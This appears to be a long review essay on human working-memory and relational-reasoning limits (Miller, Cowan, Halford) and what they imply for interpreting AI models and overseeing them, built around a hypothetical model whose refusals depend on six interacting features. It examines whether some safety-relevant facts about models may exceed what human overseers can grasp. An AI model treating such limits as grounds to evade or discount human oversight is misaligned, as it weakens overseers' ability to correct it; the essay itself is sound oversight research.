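# Limits on human relational reasoning and what they mean for AI interpretability and oversight

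## What the claim is and the terms it uses

Relational reasoning is the ability to work out how several variables relate to one another. For example, someone planning a trip might consider how weather, distance and budget together determine the route. Psychologists have evidence that a person can relate only about four such variables in a single mental step. Researchers who try to explain the inner workings of AI models have started to cite this limit, because an explanation is of little use to someone who cannot understand it. The limit is also the basis for a broader claim about safety, that some facts about an AI model may involve too many interdependent variables for any human overseer to understand.

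In a hypothetical case, an overseer has to judge when a language model will refuse a dangerous request. Colleagues who have studied the model's internals explain that the answer depends on six features, which are units of internal activity that each stand for something describable. The six features represent the mention of a weapon, a fictional text, a user who claims to be a professional, a medical setting, a young user, and a demand for step-by-step instructions. If each feature made refusal more or less likely by a fixed amount, the overseer could consider them one at a time and add up their effects. But in this model, each feature changes the effect of the others. For example, fiction makes refusal less likely, unless the user wants step-by-step instructions. In that case fiction makes refusal more likely, unless the user also claims to be a professional, and so on through all six features.

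Six features that are each on or off have $2^6 = 64$ combinations. To know what the fiction feature does, the overseer has to know which of the other five are active, and those five have 32 combinations. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on the values of others, so nobody can interpret that variable's effect in isolation. The difficulty comes from the interactions rather than the length of the explanation. If 600 features each added a fixed amount, the explanation would run for pages, but the overseer could still check it line by line.

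### From seven items to four

Working memory is the small store of information that a person can keep active and use at one moment. The best-known figure for its size comes from the psychologist George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), which brought together two kinds of experiment that both gave answers near seven. In one, listeners heard a tone and had to say which of a known set it was. They never confused tones in sets of two or three, rarely did with four, and often made mistakes with five or more. In the other, people heard a list and repeated it back, managing about seven items.

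Miller suspected that the match was a coincidence, because the two limits behaved differently. People could judge tones only up to a fixed amount of information, but their memory for lists was limited to a roughly constant number of chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person treats as one unit after learning it or naming it. People could repeat about nine binary digits, at one bit each, and about five one-syllable English words, at about ten bits each, so the information they held rose from about 9 bits to about 50 while the number of items fell by a little under half. Someone new to telegraphy hears each dot and dash as a chunk. With practice the letters become the chunks, then the words. One experimenter, Sidney Smith, drilled himself in renaming groups of binary digits until he could repeat about 40 digits in a row.

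Chunks also make the number seven hard to interpret. Someone who repeats back the letters "fbicbsibmirs" may have stored twelve items, or only the four chunks FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, treated Miller's seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and looked for experiments in which people had little chance to group or rehearse the items. Some experimenters had flashed more items than anyone could encode in the time, and others had made people repeat a single word while the list was presented. Under such conditions people kept three to five chunks, about four on average.

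Even that may be too high. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, a more recent paper on working memory, describes an experiment by Chen and Cowan in which people who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether the chunks were single words or well-learned pairs. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* treats the definition and measurement of the underlying resource as an open dispute.

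### Storing and relating

All these figures measure how much people can store. In *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (1998), Halford, Wilson and Phillips argued that storage is the wrong measure for reasoning. They give the example of adding 79 and 86 mentally. Most people first add 9 and 6 to get 15. They put the 5 aside, carry the 1, add 7, 8 and 1 to get 16, and then recall the 5 to get 165. The 5 has to be stored while they add the tens, but it doesn't affect that sum. The 9 and the 6 had to be used together, because neither determines the answer without the other. Halford and colleagues use the word "processing" only for cases like the 9 and the 6, where information constrains a decision. They cite experiments in which holding items in memory did not necessarily interfere with reasoning done at the same time, which would be surprising if both relied on one store of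 fixed size.

A later memory experiment, reported in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019), supports the same conclusion. People saw word lists of different lengths and were then tested on one word from the list. They made more errors on longer lists, but they mostly confused the right word with another from the same list and very rarely chose a word that had not been there. They still knew the words but had lost the bindings, the temporary links that let them pick out the right one. This is evidence about memory and only indirectly about reasoning, but it suggests that people lose the connections between items before they lose the items themselves.

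Halford and colleagues propose a soft limit on relating of one relation among four variables at a time. They define a task's relational complexity as the number of interacting variables in its hardest single step.

The limit of four chunks in storage is easy to confuse with the limit of four variables in relational reasoning. Cowan mentions the Halford group among several who had proposed a similar limit, but also lists the idea that storage and processing have separate limits among the views opposed to a single four-chunk capacity. Evidence that people can store four chunks is therefore not, on its own, evidence that they can relate four variables. The overseer in the made-up case could probably memorise the names of the six features in a minute or two, but that wouldn't show that they could work out how the features combine.

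### Features, circuits and oversight

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), essentially defines interpretability as the effort to find out what an AI model has learned and what makes it act in a given way. This goes further than recording the model's answers. Interpretability is necessary because developers design the training procedure but do not write the rules that the model ends up with. Inside a model, researchers find activations, which are long lists of numbers that change with every input.

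A feature is a pattern in those numbers that goes with some concept and that changes the model's behaviour when researchers strengthen or suppress it. The pattern is often, but not always, spread over many neurons, the model's basic computing units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model's activity with single neurons can take about as few units as describing it with the patterns that specialised tools extract. The number of features in an explanation, including the six in the refusal case, therefore depends partly on which unit the researcher chose.

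A circuit is the subset of a model's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. For example, in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) looked for the connections that build up a refusal signal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available language model. They removed the signal, then restored the model's original activity along selected connections only. Restoring it along 699 of the 260,956 candidate connections brought back almost 99% of the signal on prompts kept aside for testing.

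The count of 699 parts does not show how many interact and how many only add their separate contributions. One signal also need not account for all of refusal. Barez and colleagues warn that a pattern that steers a model towards or away from refusing may capture only some of how the model represents refusal, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes features that several kinds of refusal share from features specific to one kind.

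Features do interact in real models. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a "refuse and redirect" feature that is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. On multiple-choice questions with a harmful intent attached, this feature works against the features the model uses to choose an answer. The model then gives similar amounts of attention to right and wrong answers, and often slightly more to the wrong one.

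Oversight means checking what an AI system does and correcting it when necessary. This is hard when the system is better at the task than the people checking it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two definitions of scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as using limited human attention effectively when training a model. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge.

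Bodkin and colleagues are more immediately worried about the volume of AI-written work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and reviewers can lose track of that much code long before any single piece is too hard for an expert to understand. They propose that the staff responsible for a piece of work explain it to independent auditors without AI assistance. The proposal doesn't require staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour any better than the industry in general can.

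Extra reviewers and time help with a large volume of material. It is much less clear that they help someone understand a single short explanation whose parts all interact, which is the case the relational limit applies to.

### The argument in three premises

Interpretability researchers first borrowed the storage figure. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) defined "cognitive chunks" as the basic units of an explanation, and asked how many an explanation contains and whether they combine in linear or nonlinear ways. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) took Miller's seven to suggest that explanations should stay within some capacity limit, but left the size of that limit to be determined by experiment. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) was less cautious. It justified models with few variables by claiming that people can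 handle only seven, plus or minus two, "cognitive entities" at a time.

More recent work also uses the relational figure. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) write that people can process only four or five interacting variables before overload, and conclude that explanations must be small. They add that $k$ features with $c$ possible values each have $c^k$ configurations, so the demand on working memory grows exponentially. This last step goes beyond Halford and colleagues, who count variables, not their values. For example, "bigger than" has two variables, however many pairs of things it is true of.

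None of these works claims that some facts about models are impossible for overseers to understand. Deriving that claim from the psychology requires three premises.

1. In one mental step, a person can relate only about four variables.
2. Some facts about a model that matter for safety depend on more variables than that acting jointly.
3. Those facts cannot be restated in steps or chunks, or handled with aids such as paper and software, without losing what the overseer needs.

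If all three premises are true, overseers cannot understand those facts. The conclusion is only about some facts, so a single fact would be enough to establish it if premises 2 and 3 both hold for that fact. For the same reason, explaining one entangled computation well does not refute the argument.

Premise 1 would be false if people could relate many more than four variables in one step, or if capacity varied so much with the task and with training that no stable figure existed. Any test has to rule out that people mentally split the task up or merged some of the variables, since either would let them succeed while staying within the limit. A limit of five would not weaken the argument for an overseer facing six interacting features, who still could not relate them all in one step. If the limit were ten, the argument would need a much larger number of entangled facts.

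Premise 2 is about models, so experiments on people can't settle it. It would be false if the computations behind safety-relevant behaviour, however large, always consisted of parts whose effects add up or that interact only two or three at a time. It would also be false if larger interactions existed but affected only details that don't matter to an overseer. The size of a circuit doesn't settle the premise either way, so someone would have to show that the parts interact and how many do so at a time.

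Halford and colleagues describe two ways people deal with problems beyond the limit, and both bear on premise 3. Segmentation splits a task into steps small enough to do one after another. Conceptual chunking recodes several related variables as one, which hides the relations among them. Premise 3 would be false if, for every fact that premise 2 covers, one of these methods or some external aid preserved what the overseer needs.

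That kind of success is easy to picture if the model refuses exactly when an odd number of the six features is active. Switching any one feature then reverses the outcome, and the other five determine whether it changes to or from a refusal, so all six interact. But the overseer can go through the features one at a time, keeping track only of whether the number of active ones so far is odd or even. If the outcomes for the 64 combinations followed no pattern, the overseer could still look up any case in a 64-row table.

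Whether a table is good enough depends on what the overseer needs it for. An overseer deciding whether to approve or overrule one refusal may only need to trace the computation, which means following it step by step to its result. An overseer predicting the result of a slightly different request has to grasp the computation, which means knowing how the result would change if any part changed. Premise 3 could therefore be true for grasping even if it is false for tracing.

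## How relational complexity is defined and counted

A limit of four variables is hard to interpret without a rule for what counts as a variable. Formally, a relation is a set of ordered lists, and its arity is the length of each list. "Is a dog" is unary, because each list has one member, such as Fido. "Bigger than" is binary, because it is the set of all pairs whose first member is bigger than the second, such as (whale, dolphin). Addition is ternary, because each instance links three numbers, such as 3, 2 and 5. Proportion, $a/b = c/d$, is quaternary.

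Halford and colleagues illustrate relations of increasing arity with the choice of a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money the diner has, the relation is binary, a set of pairs that each match an amount of money to a restaurant. If the importance of the occasion also matters, and more so when the diner has plenty of money, the relation is ternary, because each entry needs an amount of money, a level of importance and a restaurant. Adding hunger, which might also make the diner extravagant unless they are really poor, makes the relation quaternary.

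The outcome counts as one of the variables in a relation. Three interacting factors make a quaternary relation because the restaurant is the fourth variable. By the same rule, the six refusal features in the overseer's case and the model's decision make a relation of seven variables. An overseer who can relate at most four variables can therefore relate at most three interacting features to a refusal.

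A relation of higher arity also connects more pairs of variables. One quaternary relation connects six pairs, while two separate binary relations over the same four variables connect only two. Someone who knows the whole restaurant relation can work out how the choice of restaurant changes when money and hunger change together. They can also infer roughly how much money the diner had from the restaurant, the occasion and the diner's hunger.

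### From relations to tasks

People rarely have to represent a whole relation at once, so a task's complexity can be lower than the arity of the relation behind it. Halford and colleagues define a task's complexity as the number of interacting variables that a person must represent in parallel (within a single decision) in the most complex step, when using the least demanding strategy humans have for the task.

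A task's relational complexity is that of its most complex step, so a long task can be easy. Counting the peas in a box may take an hour, but each step involves only the count so far and the next pea.

A short task can be hard for the same reason. "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" has only nine words, and it means that the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept. Although the sentence involves three people, Halford and colleagues count five variables, one for each role the listener has to fill: who saw, who was seen, who met, who was met, and who slept. Most English sentences let a listener settle some roles before hearing the rest. Here the nouns all come first, and any of the three people could plausibly do any of the three things, so the listener can't be sure of any role until the whole sentence makes sense.

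The count of five depends heavily on the words "available to humans". Halford and colleagues list rules for working out the sentence. If no noun can be the subject of two verbs, the object of two verbs, or both subject and object of the same verb, there are 18 ways to assign the nouns. The phrase "the man saw" cuts these to 6, "the girl the man saw" to 3, and "the boy the girl the man saw met" to one. Someone with these rules on paper could therefore solve the sentence in small steps, but Halford and colleagues claim that English speakers generally have no such strategy ready when they hear the sentence.

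Another of their examples, from the educational psychologist John Sweller, is a puzzle about weekdays. The solver has to name tomorrow, given that "five days after the day before yesterday is Friday". The answer is Wednesday. Everyone knows the order of the days, and each step is trivial. Finding the steps is hard because the solver can work out today's weekday only by combining "five days after", "the day before yesterday" and "Friday".

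The least demanding strategy can involve relating far fewer variables at once than the full relation contains. If the model refuses exactly when an odd number of the six features are active, the relation has seven variables, but an overseer who keeps a running tally of odd or even relates only three at a time (the old tally, the next feature and the new tally). Adding up 600 separate contributions one by one also takes three variables per step.

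However, carrying out a procedure can have a different count from understanding why it works. In *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*, their 1998 reply to critics, Halford, Wilson and Phillips discuss checking whether 4/8 equals 12/24. Someone can compute 0.5 from each pair and compare the results without relating more than three numbers at a time. But to plan this procedure, or to see why it is valid, they must represent how all four numbers are related. This is close to the difference between tracing and grasping, so a low count for tracing doesn't guarantee a low count for grasping.

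The count excludes anything that stays constant. In their reply, Halford and colleagues compare two sets of equations to solve for $x$. The first is $x+4=7$, $x+3=7$, $x+4=8$ and $x+3=8$, and the second is $x+1=7$, $x+1=8$, $x+1=5$ and $x+1=6$. Every equation has five symbols, but three quantities vary across the first set and only two across the second, because the added number is always 1. They therefore score the sets as three and two. They think the second set is probably easier, but they offer this as an intuition and cite no experiment.

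### Why some variables have to be considered together

The counting rule depends on there being a reason why a person can't always consider variables one at a time. Halford and colleagues take that reason from analysis of variance, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors in an experiment. The reply treats that method's rule for interactions as the objective criterion for complexity: if sources of information interact, a person has to consider them jointly.

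Their example is a pair of statements, "John is smarter than Stan" and "Tom is smarter than John". On its own, the first statement puts John first or second among the three, and the other puts him second or third. Together they put him second, with Tom first and Stan third. The step that combines them is therefore ternary, although each statement is binary.

The economist W. Bentley MacLeod (1998) reached a similar view in *Is multi-tasking complex?*, a commentary on the article. He imagined a manager who divides resources among several activities. With no overall budget, the manager can decide on each activity separately, so deciding on ten takes ten times as much work as deciding on one. Under a fixed budget, the right amount for each activity depends on all the others, which makes the problem much harder even with the same activities.

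Halford and colleagues test whether a relation's variables must be kept together by splitting the relation into smaller ones, rejoining them, and checking whether the result matches the original. For example, suppose John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. These three facts form a ternary relation of person, game and place. But the game alone determines the place, so the relation can be split into one list of who played what and another of where each game took place. Rejoining the lists gives back the original three facts, so the relation is effectively binary.

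If we add a fourth fact, that Mark also played soccer at the school, rejoining the same split produces the false fact that John played soccer there. Splitting by person or by place also produces false facts. The relation is now ternary, and nobody could tell this from the number of facts or the column labels.

A person who can't hold all the variables in mind may leave some out. Halford and colleagues compare this to running an experiment with three factors and analysing it two factors at a time, which recovers most of the findings but misses the three-way interaction. They expect such a person to be right in most respects, but this is too optimistic for some relations. In the odd-number refusal case, if all combinations of features are equally common, an overseer who ignores one of the six will predict the model's decision correctly half the time, which is no better than guessing.

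### Why each extra variable might cost so much

Halford and colleagues propose an explanation for why the human limit is so low, based on artificial neural networks that represent relations. In their model, each concept is a list of $n$ numbers. To represent "John loves Mary", the network takes one number from each of the lists for "loves", "John" and "Mary" and multiplies them together. It does this for every possible combination and stores each product in its own unit. The result is a tensor product.

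Recording only that John is a lover and that Mary is loved would take fewer units, but if the network also recorded that Tom loves Wendy, it would have two lovers and two loved people and no record of who loves whom. Multiplying the complete triple keeps each lover paired with the person they love. Further facts about who loves whom can share the same units, so they don't increase the number needed.

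A relation of arity $a$ needs $a+1$ lists, one for each variable and one for the name of the relation. The number of units is therefore

$$n^{a+1}.$$

With lists of 16 numbers, the totals are as follows.

| Relation | Lists multiplied | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Unary | 2 | 256 |
| Binary | 3 | 4,096 |
| Ternary | 4 | 65,536 |
| Quaternary | 5 | 1,048,576 |
| Five variables | 6 | 16,777,216 |

Each extra variable multiplies the number of units needed by 16, so a system with a fixed supply would soon run out. This fits the general idea that relating more variables takes many more resources, while storing more facts takes few. But the formula doesn't explain why the limit would be four. The highest arity a system can handle depends on the length of the lists and the number of units available, and Halford and colleagues don't derive either from measurements of the brain.

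Their own simulations make the cut-off even less sharp. They deleted up to 93.75% of the units in a quaternary network with lists of 16, which left as many units as an intact ternary network has, and the network still reliably distinguished stored facts from false ones. They take this as a reason to expect a soft limit, with performance getting gradually worse as variables are added.

A different kind of network, in which the units for each variable fire in their own time slot, provides some support for a limit of about four variables. Shastri and Ajjanagadde, who developed one such model, estimated that about five slots fit into a cycle, which is enough for the name of a relation and four variables. They also suggested that up to ten items could be related if some interference between them was acceptable.

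Tony Plate (1998) questioned whether the exponential growth in storage is necessary. In *Chunks, bindings, STAR, and Holographic Reduced Representations*, he calculated that multiplying four lists of 10,000 numbers would take $10^{16}$ bits of storage. He preferred a scheme that compresses each fact into a list of fixed length and keeps the facts in a separate memory, so that storage grows only with the number of facts. Halford and colleagues had argued that the separate memory could need as much storage as their own method in the worst case, and that compressed lists lacked some properties of human relational knowledge. But in their reply they accept that schemes of this kind, with a suitable memory added, can represent and retrieve relations. The tensor model is therefore one possible explanation for the limit, and the evidence that the limit exists has to come from experiments on people.

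### The objections of 1998

Several commentators criticised the counting method. Sweller (1998) thought the measure promising, and his research group used a similar one, but in *Can we measure working memory without contamination from knowledge held in long-term memory?* he doubted that anyone could assign a number to a task without knowing who was doing it. Velocity, distance and time are nominally three variables, but a novice who still has to work out what the terms mean has more to deal with. An expert has fewer, because they recognise which quantities are known and recall the matching procedure.

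Sweller's other objection was that tasks of identical form can differ greatly in difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Researchers had written versions with the same logical structure but different cover stories, and some were 16 times as hard as others. Sweller also turned the weekday puzzle into a question about numbers, which most people find much easier: if adding 5 to a number and then subtracting 2 gives 10, what is one more than the original number?

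In their reply, Halford and colleagues agree that expertise changes the count. They argue that tasks of the same form can differ in complexity because people may approach them differently. If Sunday is 1 and Friday is 6, the weekday puzzle becomes $x+5-2-1=6$, where $x$ is tomorrow. The solver calculates $5-2=3$, then $3-1=2$, and finally $x=6-2=4$, which is Wednesday. No step relates more than three numbers, and anyone who has learned algebra already knows what to do next. In the word version, the solver has to invent the procedure, and Halford and colleagues attribute the load to that planning.

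This is plausible, but the reply gives no count for the planning step, so nobody can check whether the difference in complexity is large enough to explain the difference in difficulty. It also doesn't show how this explanation would account for the 16-fold difference between versions of the Tower of Hanoi.

The psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone (1998) criticized this weakness more strongly in *To appraise developmental difficulty or mental demand, relational complexity is not enough*. To move the largest disc in a three-disc Tower of Hanoi, a player must first move the smallest disc and then the middle one. Each of the three moves involves a disc and a peg, which makes six variables, yet people solve the puzzle. Halford and colleagues explain that players treat the two smaller discs as one object, which reduces the count to four, and deal with the pair afterwards. Pascual-Leone objected that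 the theory had no rules for when people merge or split things in this way. He therefore called chunking and segmentation "theoretical loopholes for explaining away empirical anomalies".

He also counted differently, assigning a proportion a complexity of six: its four numbers, one of the two ratios, and the operation that compares them. Halford and colleagues reply that a ratio counts only if the person computes it, and that four variables are enough to define a proportion.

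The reply answers the charge of loopholes with the splitting test and the rule that nobody can use the relations inside a chunk while treating it as one unit. For example, a player who has merged two discs can't decide in the same step how to move one relative to the other. This answers part of the objection. An experimenter can identify which shortcuts would make a decision impossible, so a task that needs every relation at once is a fair test of the theory. But the test and the rule don't predict which of the permitted shortcuts a particular person will find, and that determines the count for most everyday tasks.

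Margaret Chalmers and Brendan McGonigle (1998) argued in *On the psychological reality of parallel relational architectures* that people mostly avoid the problem by working serially. Seven-year-olds can put eight objects in order of size. Chalmers and McGonigle thought the theory would have to treat this as a relation of eight variables, far more than even an adult can handle. If the theory's defenders answered that children do the task in ternary steps, they would have to explain why children don't use binary steps, which would be even less demanding.

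The first part of this misreads the definition, which counts variables per step, not per task. The second is a better question, and Halford and colleagues answer it with the example of a child who knows that A is bigger than C and then learns that A is bigger than B. The order could still be ABC or ACB. Learning that B is bigger than C settles it, but only together with what the child already knows, so the deciding step involves three items. Halford and colleagues agree that people avoid processing more in parallel than they need to, and that some ordering tasks need no relations at all. Pigeons, for example, can learn to choose correctly between two items they have never seen together, apparently because training has made them prefer some items to others.

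Evidence in another commentary favours Halford and colleagues on this point. In *Relational complexity, the central executive, and prefrontal cortex*, James Waltz, Barbara Knowlton and Keith Holyoak (1998) describe an experiment in which people had to arrange names by height from statements such as "Bob is taller than Fred". When the statements came in order of height, so that each new name went on the end of the line, patients with widespread damage to the prefrontal cortex scored above 80%, about as well as healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere. When the statements were scrambled, so that people had to combine two of them, the prefrontal patients' scores fell to chance, while the other groups stayed above 80%. Both versions had the same number of names and statements, so the length of the task can't explain the drop. However, the experiment compares only two variables with three,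 so it doesn't show where the limit lies in healthy adults.

### How far the count can be fixed in advance

If researchers can adjust a measure after seeing the results, no result can count against it. The developmental psychologist Usha Goswami raised a similar objection in her commentary. Halford and colleagues took children's failure on a task as proof that the children couldn't handle ternary relations, but if children passed, the researchers could say they had used simpler relations. There was no independent test of which relations a child had used.

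Halford and colleagues set out a procedure for measuring a task's relational complexity. The investigator first works out how people do the task, confirms this with separate evidence, and counts the variables in the hardest step. The investigator then tests whether changing the count changes performance while everything else stays the same. The material should be new, so that nobody has already learned to group its variables into chunks. A puzzle about the heights of invented people meets this condition, because everyone understands height but nobody has memorised the order. Halford and colleagues say they used the method to predict effects in several areas before anyone had observed them, including effects in how children judge which side of a balance will go down.

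Later researchers have built tests with the levels of complexity set beforehand. Hansell, Halford and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, gave 787 people aged 15 to 29 three tasks, each with items at two or three levels. Participants answered questions about who did what in a sentence, put letters in order using statements about pairs of them, and filled in a cell of a grid in which each symbol could appear only once in every row and column. A single underlying score accounted for 63.9% of the variation across the three tasks. When 20 pairs of twins took the tests again, their scores from the two sessions correlated at 0.78.

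This shows that researchers can fix the levels in advance and get a fairly stable score from very different material. It is weaker evidence that the score measures the number of variables a person can relate, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others, and this score correlated at 0.65 with IQ.

The count is therefore most reliable for short, unfamiliar puzzles that prevent people from working in steps, and least reliable for experts with familiar material, where an investigator must first find out how each person approaches the task. Someone reading an explanation of an AI model is usually closer to the expert. They may know the field, can reread a diagram as often as they like, and decide for themselves what to group together. The splitting test can show how many parts of the explanation depend on one another, but how many a reader must consider at once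 also depends on how they read it.

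## The evidence for a limit of about four variables

Statistical interactions are useful for testing the limit because describing an interaction correctly requires considering all of its factors. Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain used them in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), probably the most direct test of the limit so far.

Thirty academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science looked at bar graphs of made-up data. All had experience with this kind of data, so unfamiliarity with the graphs could not easily explain poor results. Each graph covered one of six everyday topics and came with an incomplete description, which participants had to complete to match the graph.

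### Reading an interaction from bars

One topic was cakes. Suppose people give fresh chocolate cake 8 points and frozen chocolate cake 6, but give fresh carrot cake 9 and frozen carrot cake 4 (the numbers are invented). They prefer fresh cake by 2 points if it is chocolate and by 5 if it is carrot. The preference for fresh cake therefore grows from chocolate to carrot by

$$(9-4)-(8-6)=3.$$

This is a two-way interaction, because flavour changes the effect of freshness. Suppose that all these cakes had icing, and that for cakes without icing the preference grows by only 1 point. Icing then changes how much flavour affects the preference for fresh cake, so the interaction is three-way. A fourth factor, such as whether the cake is for a party, could change the effect of icing. In *How much information is too much information?*, a 2005 University of Queensland press release about the experiment,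 Halford describes a four-way interaction as "relations between relations between relations between pairs of bars".

If every factor has two levels, a graph of a $k$-way interaction needs $2^k$ bars, so each extra factor doubles its size. Simply comparing three-way and four-way problems would therefore mix up the number of variables with the amount of material. The team instead compared one three-way problem with two two-way problems, which also have eight bars in total, and one four-way problem with two three-way problems. They also kept the amount of text similar.

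Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. Confidence also fell, and one comment on the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". In *How working memory capacity constrains the learning of relational concepts*, Chuderski and Chuderska (2013) describe the experiment's accuracy as quite high for two-way and three-way problems, with a radical fall at four-way.

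The matching rules out the simple explanation that four-way problems just take more work. Someone who solved a four-way problem entirely by subtraction would need 15 subtractions, against 14 for two three-way problems. But they would also have to remember more partial results. When comparing the last pair of bars, they would have to keep two earlier results in mind in a three-way problem, three in a four-way problem, and four in a five-way problem. People can store only about three or four chunks, so a limit on storage could make them fail at the same point as a limit on how many variables they can relate.

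Whether the limit is on storing information or on relating variables makes little difference unless the overseer can take notes. It then matters a lot, because writing down partial results directly relieves a storage limit. The experiment shows that people have great trouble working out four-way interactions in their heads, but it is weaker evidence that they couldn't relate the variables if they had nothing to remember.

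Thirty people is also a small sample. It is enough to detect a large drop in average performance, but an average at chance doesn't show that no individual could do the task. The participants had probably also had the least practice with the problems they found hardest, because researchers often come across two-way interactions but seldom see four-way ones.

Bar graphs may have made the task harder. In *Learning to detect patterns in 2 × 2 graphs*, 416 people learned to spot patterns in graphs with two factors, and their success depended strongly on the type of graph. Many of those looking for interactions in line graphs did well above chance. *Older Adults' Pattern Detection in 2×2 Graphs* describes a similar experiment with 480 people aged 65 or over, who detected interactions more accurately in line graphs than in bar graphs of the same numbers. This is plausible because a two-way interaction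 in a line graph appears as two lines with different slopes, which a viewer can see without comparing any differences.

However, better graphs don't seem to make interactions easy to understand. *Comparing the Efficacy of Static and Dynamic Graph Types* found that people had difficulty perceiving interactions in every format it tested. The 2005 team also used bars on both sides of each matched comparison, so the format alone can't explain the drop at four-way interactions. The format could still have affected where the drop occurred, because when all 16 bars belong to one problem, a reader has to compare them across a wider display.

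Halford also concludes in the press release that people could not understand a world with five dimensions. The experiment doesn't show this, because people can reason about five-dimensional spaces with algebra, one coordinate at a time. He is more convincing when he warns that workers under time pressure who face too many variables may simplify the task, leave something out and so make the wrong decision. The drop in confidence suggests that the participants noticed when the task was too hard for them, but the description they had to complete named every factor. An overseer who has left out a feature may have nothing to remind them of it.

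### Whether a four-way interaction has four variables or five

The 2005 result is usually summarised as a limit of four variables, but that number depends on a change in how Halford and his co-authors counted variables. The 1998 article that defined relational complexity counted the outcome, such as the choice of restaurant, as a variable. By that rule, a four-way interaction has five variables: freshness, flavour, icing, the type of event, and how much people like the cake.

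The 2005 team counted four variables because of how they worded the descriptions. A description started from a statement such as "People prefer fresh cakes to frozen cakes" and treated this preference as a single quantity that the other factors increased or decreased, so one factor (freshness) and the outcome (liking) counted as one variable.

| Interaction | Bars | Variables, counting the outcome separately | Variables, with one factor and the outcome merged | Result |
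|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | 4 | 3 | 2 | Quite high accuracy |
| Three-way | 8 | 4 | 3 | Quite high accuracy |
| Four-way | 16 | 5 | 4 | Sharp fall in accuracy, slower answers |
| Five-way | 32 | 6 | 5 | Chance |

If we count the outcome as a separate variable, people coped well with four variables, had trouble with five, and failed completely at six. If we don't count it separately, each of these numbers is one lower.

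The theory allows merging as long as the decision doesn't need the relations inside the merged variable. Someone judging whether the preference for fresh cake is larger for carrot than for chocolate can ignore the heights of the individual bars once they know the two preferences. But the same reasoning allows more merging. The increase in the preference from chocolate to carrot is also a single quantity, which icing can make larger or smaller. A reader who treated it that way would have only three variables left in a four-way problem. The wording encouraged participants to merge once, but it couldn't prevent them from merging again.

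The experiment shows quite precisely how many factors people find difficult, but much less precisely how many variables. The number of factors is more useful in practice. In the refusal example, an overseer could treat "the difference that fiction makes to refusal" as one variable and ask how the other features change it. On the 2005 evidence, they would probably manage three interacting features, struggle with four and be guessing at five. Six is too many, whether we count factors or variables. A plan that needed overseers to handle four interacting features would be risky, even though it might seem to respect a "limit of four".

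### Latin squares

Psychologists have also looked for the limit with the Latin square task, the grid puzzle that Hansell and colleagues used. It resembles a small sudoku with four shapes in a 4 × 4 grid, and the solver must work out which shape belongs in a marked cell.

*Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* describes puzzles at three levels of complexity. Binary puzzles need information from a single row or column. For example, a row with a circle, a square and a cross must have a triangle in its last cell. Ternary puzzles need a row and a column together, and quaternary puzzles need several rows and columns.

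In one quaternary puzzle, the marked cell is at the left end of the top row, a circle is at the right end, and the two cells between them are empty. Lower down, the second and third columns each contain a cross. The top row must have a cross, but it can't be in the second or third column, and the circle fills the fourth. The cross must therefore go in the marked cell. Neither the top row nor any single column is enough to give this answer.

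Researchers can also make a puzzle longer without making it more complex in this sense. In a two-step binary puzzle from *Planning Following Stroke*, for example, the solver has to fill in another cell first and remember the result.

This separation helps with the main ambiguity in the bar-graph experiment. Birney and Beckmann (2022), in *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility*, describe a version of the puzzle in which solvers can record the contents of other cells as they go, so they have less to remember but must still combine the rows and columns themselves. They report that changes to complexity, memory load, time limits and puzzle size each help predict fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, to varying extents. This suggests that relating information and storing it contribute to performance at least partly separately.

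The task is much weaker evidence that the limit is four. Its puzzles usually stop at four variables, so it can show that puzzles get harder as people have to combine more rows and columns, but not that people fail at five variables. The number of variables also depends on counting the contents of a row as one unit. If each shape were a variable, even the easy row with three shapes and a gap would involve four.

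People may also solve quaternary puzzles in steps. In the example above, a solver could rule out the second column, then the third, then the fourth, without ever considering them together. A time limit makes this harder. In *Increased cognitive complexity reveals abnormal brain network activity*, each puzzle stayed on the screen for five seconds, followed by two seconds to respond. But a practised solver may well be able to check a few columns one by one in five seconds.

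### Differences between people

Four is an average, and people vary a lot around it. Chuderski and Chuderska say that working memory capacity ranges from roughly one to six chunks, and that few people can handle relations among more than four variables. An organisation could therefore select overseers who can handle one or two more variables than average, although it would need more than one test to identify them. When Hansell and colleagues retested people, the correlation between sessions was as low as 0.44 for a single task, much lower than for the combined score.

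These differences also allow a test of the theory. If storing and relating share one capacity that averages about four, nearly everyone should be able to learn a binary relation, and most people should manage a ternary one. Only people with a capacity of four or more should be able to learn a quaternary relation, so scores on memory tests should predict success best for quaternary relations. Chuderski and Chuderska derived this prediction from Halford's theory, and note that the 1998 article doesn't state it.

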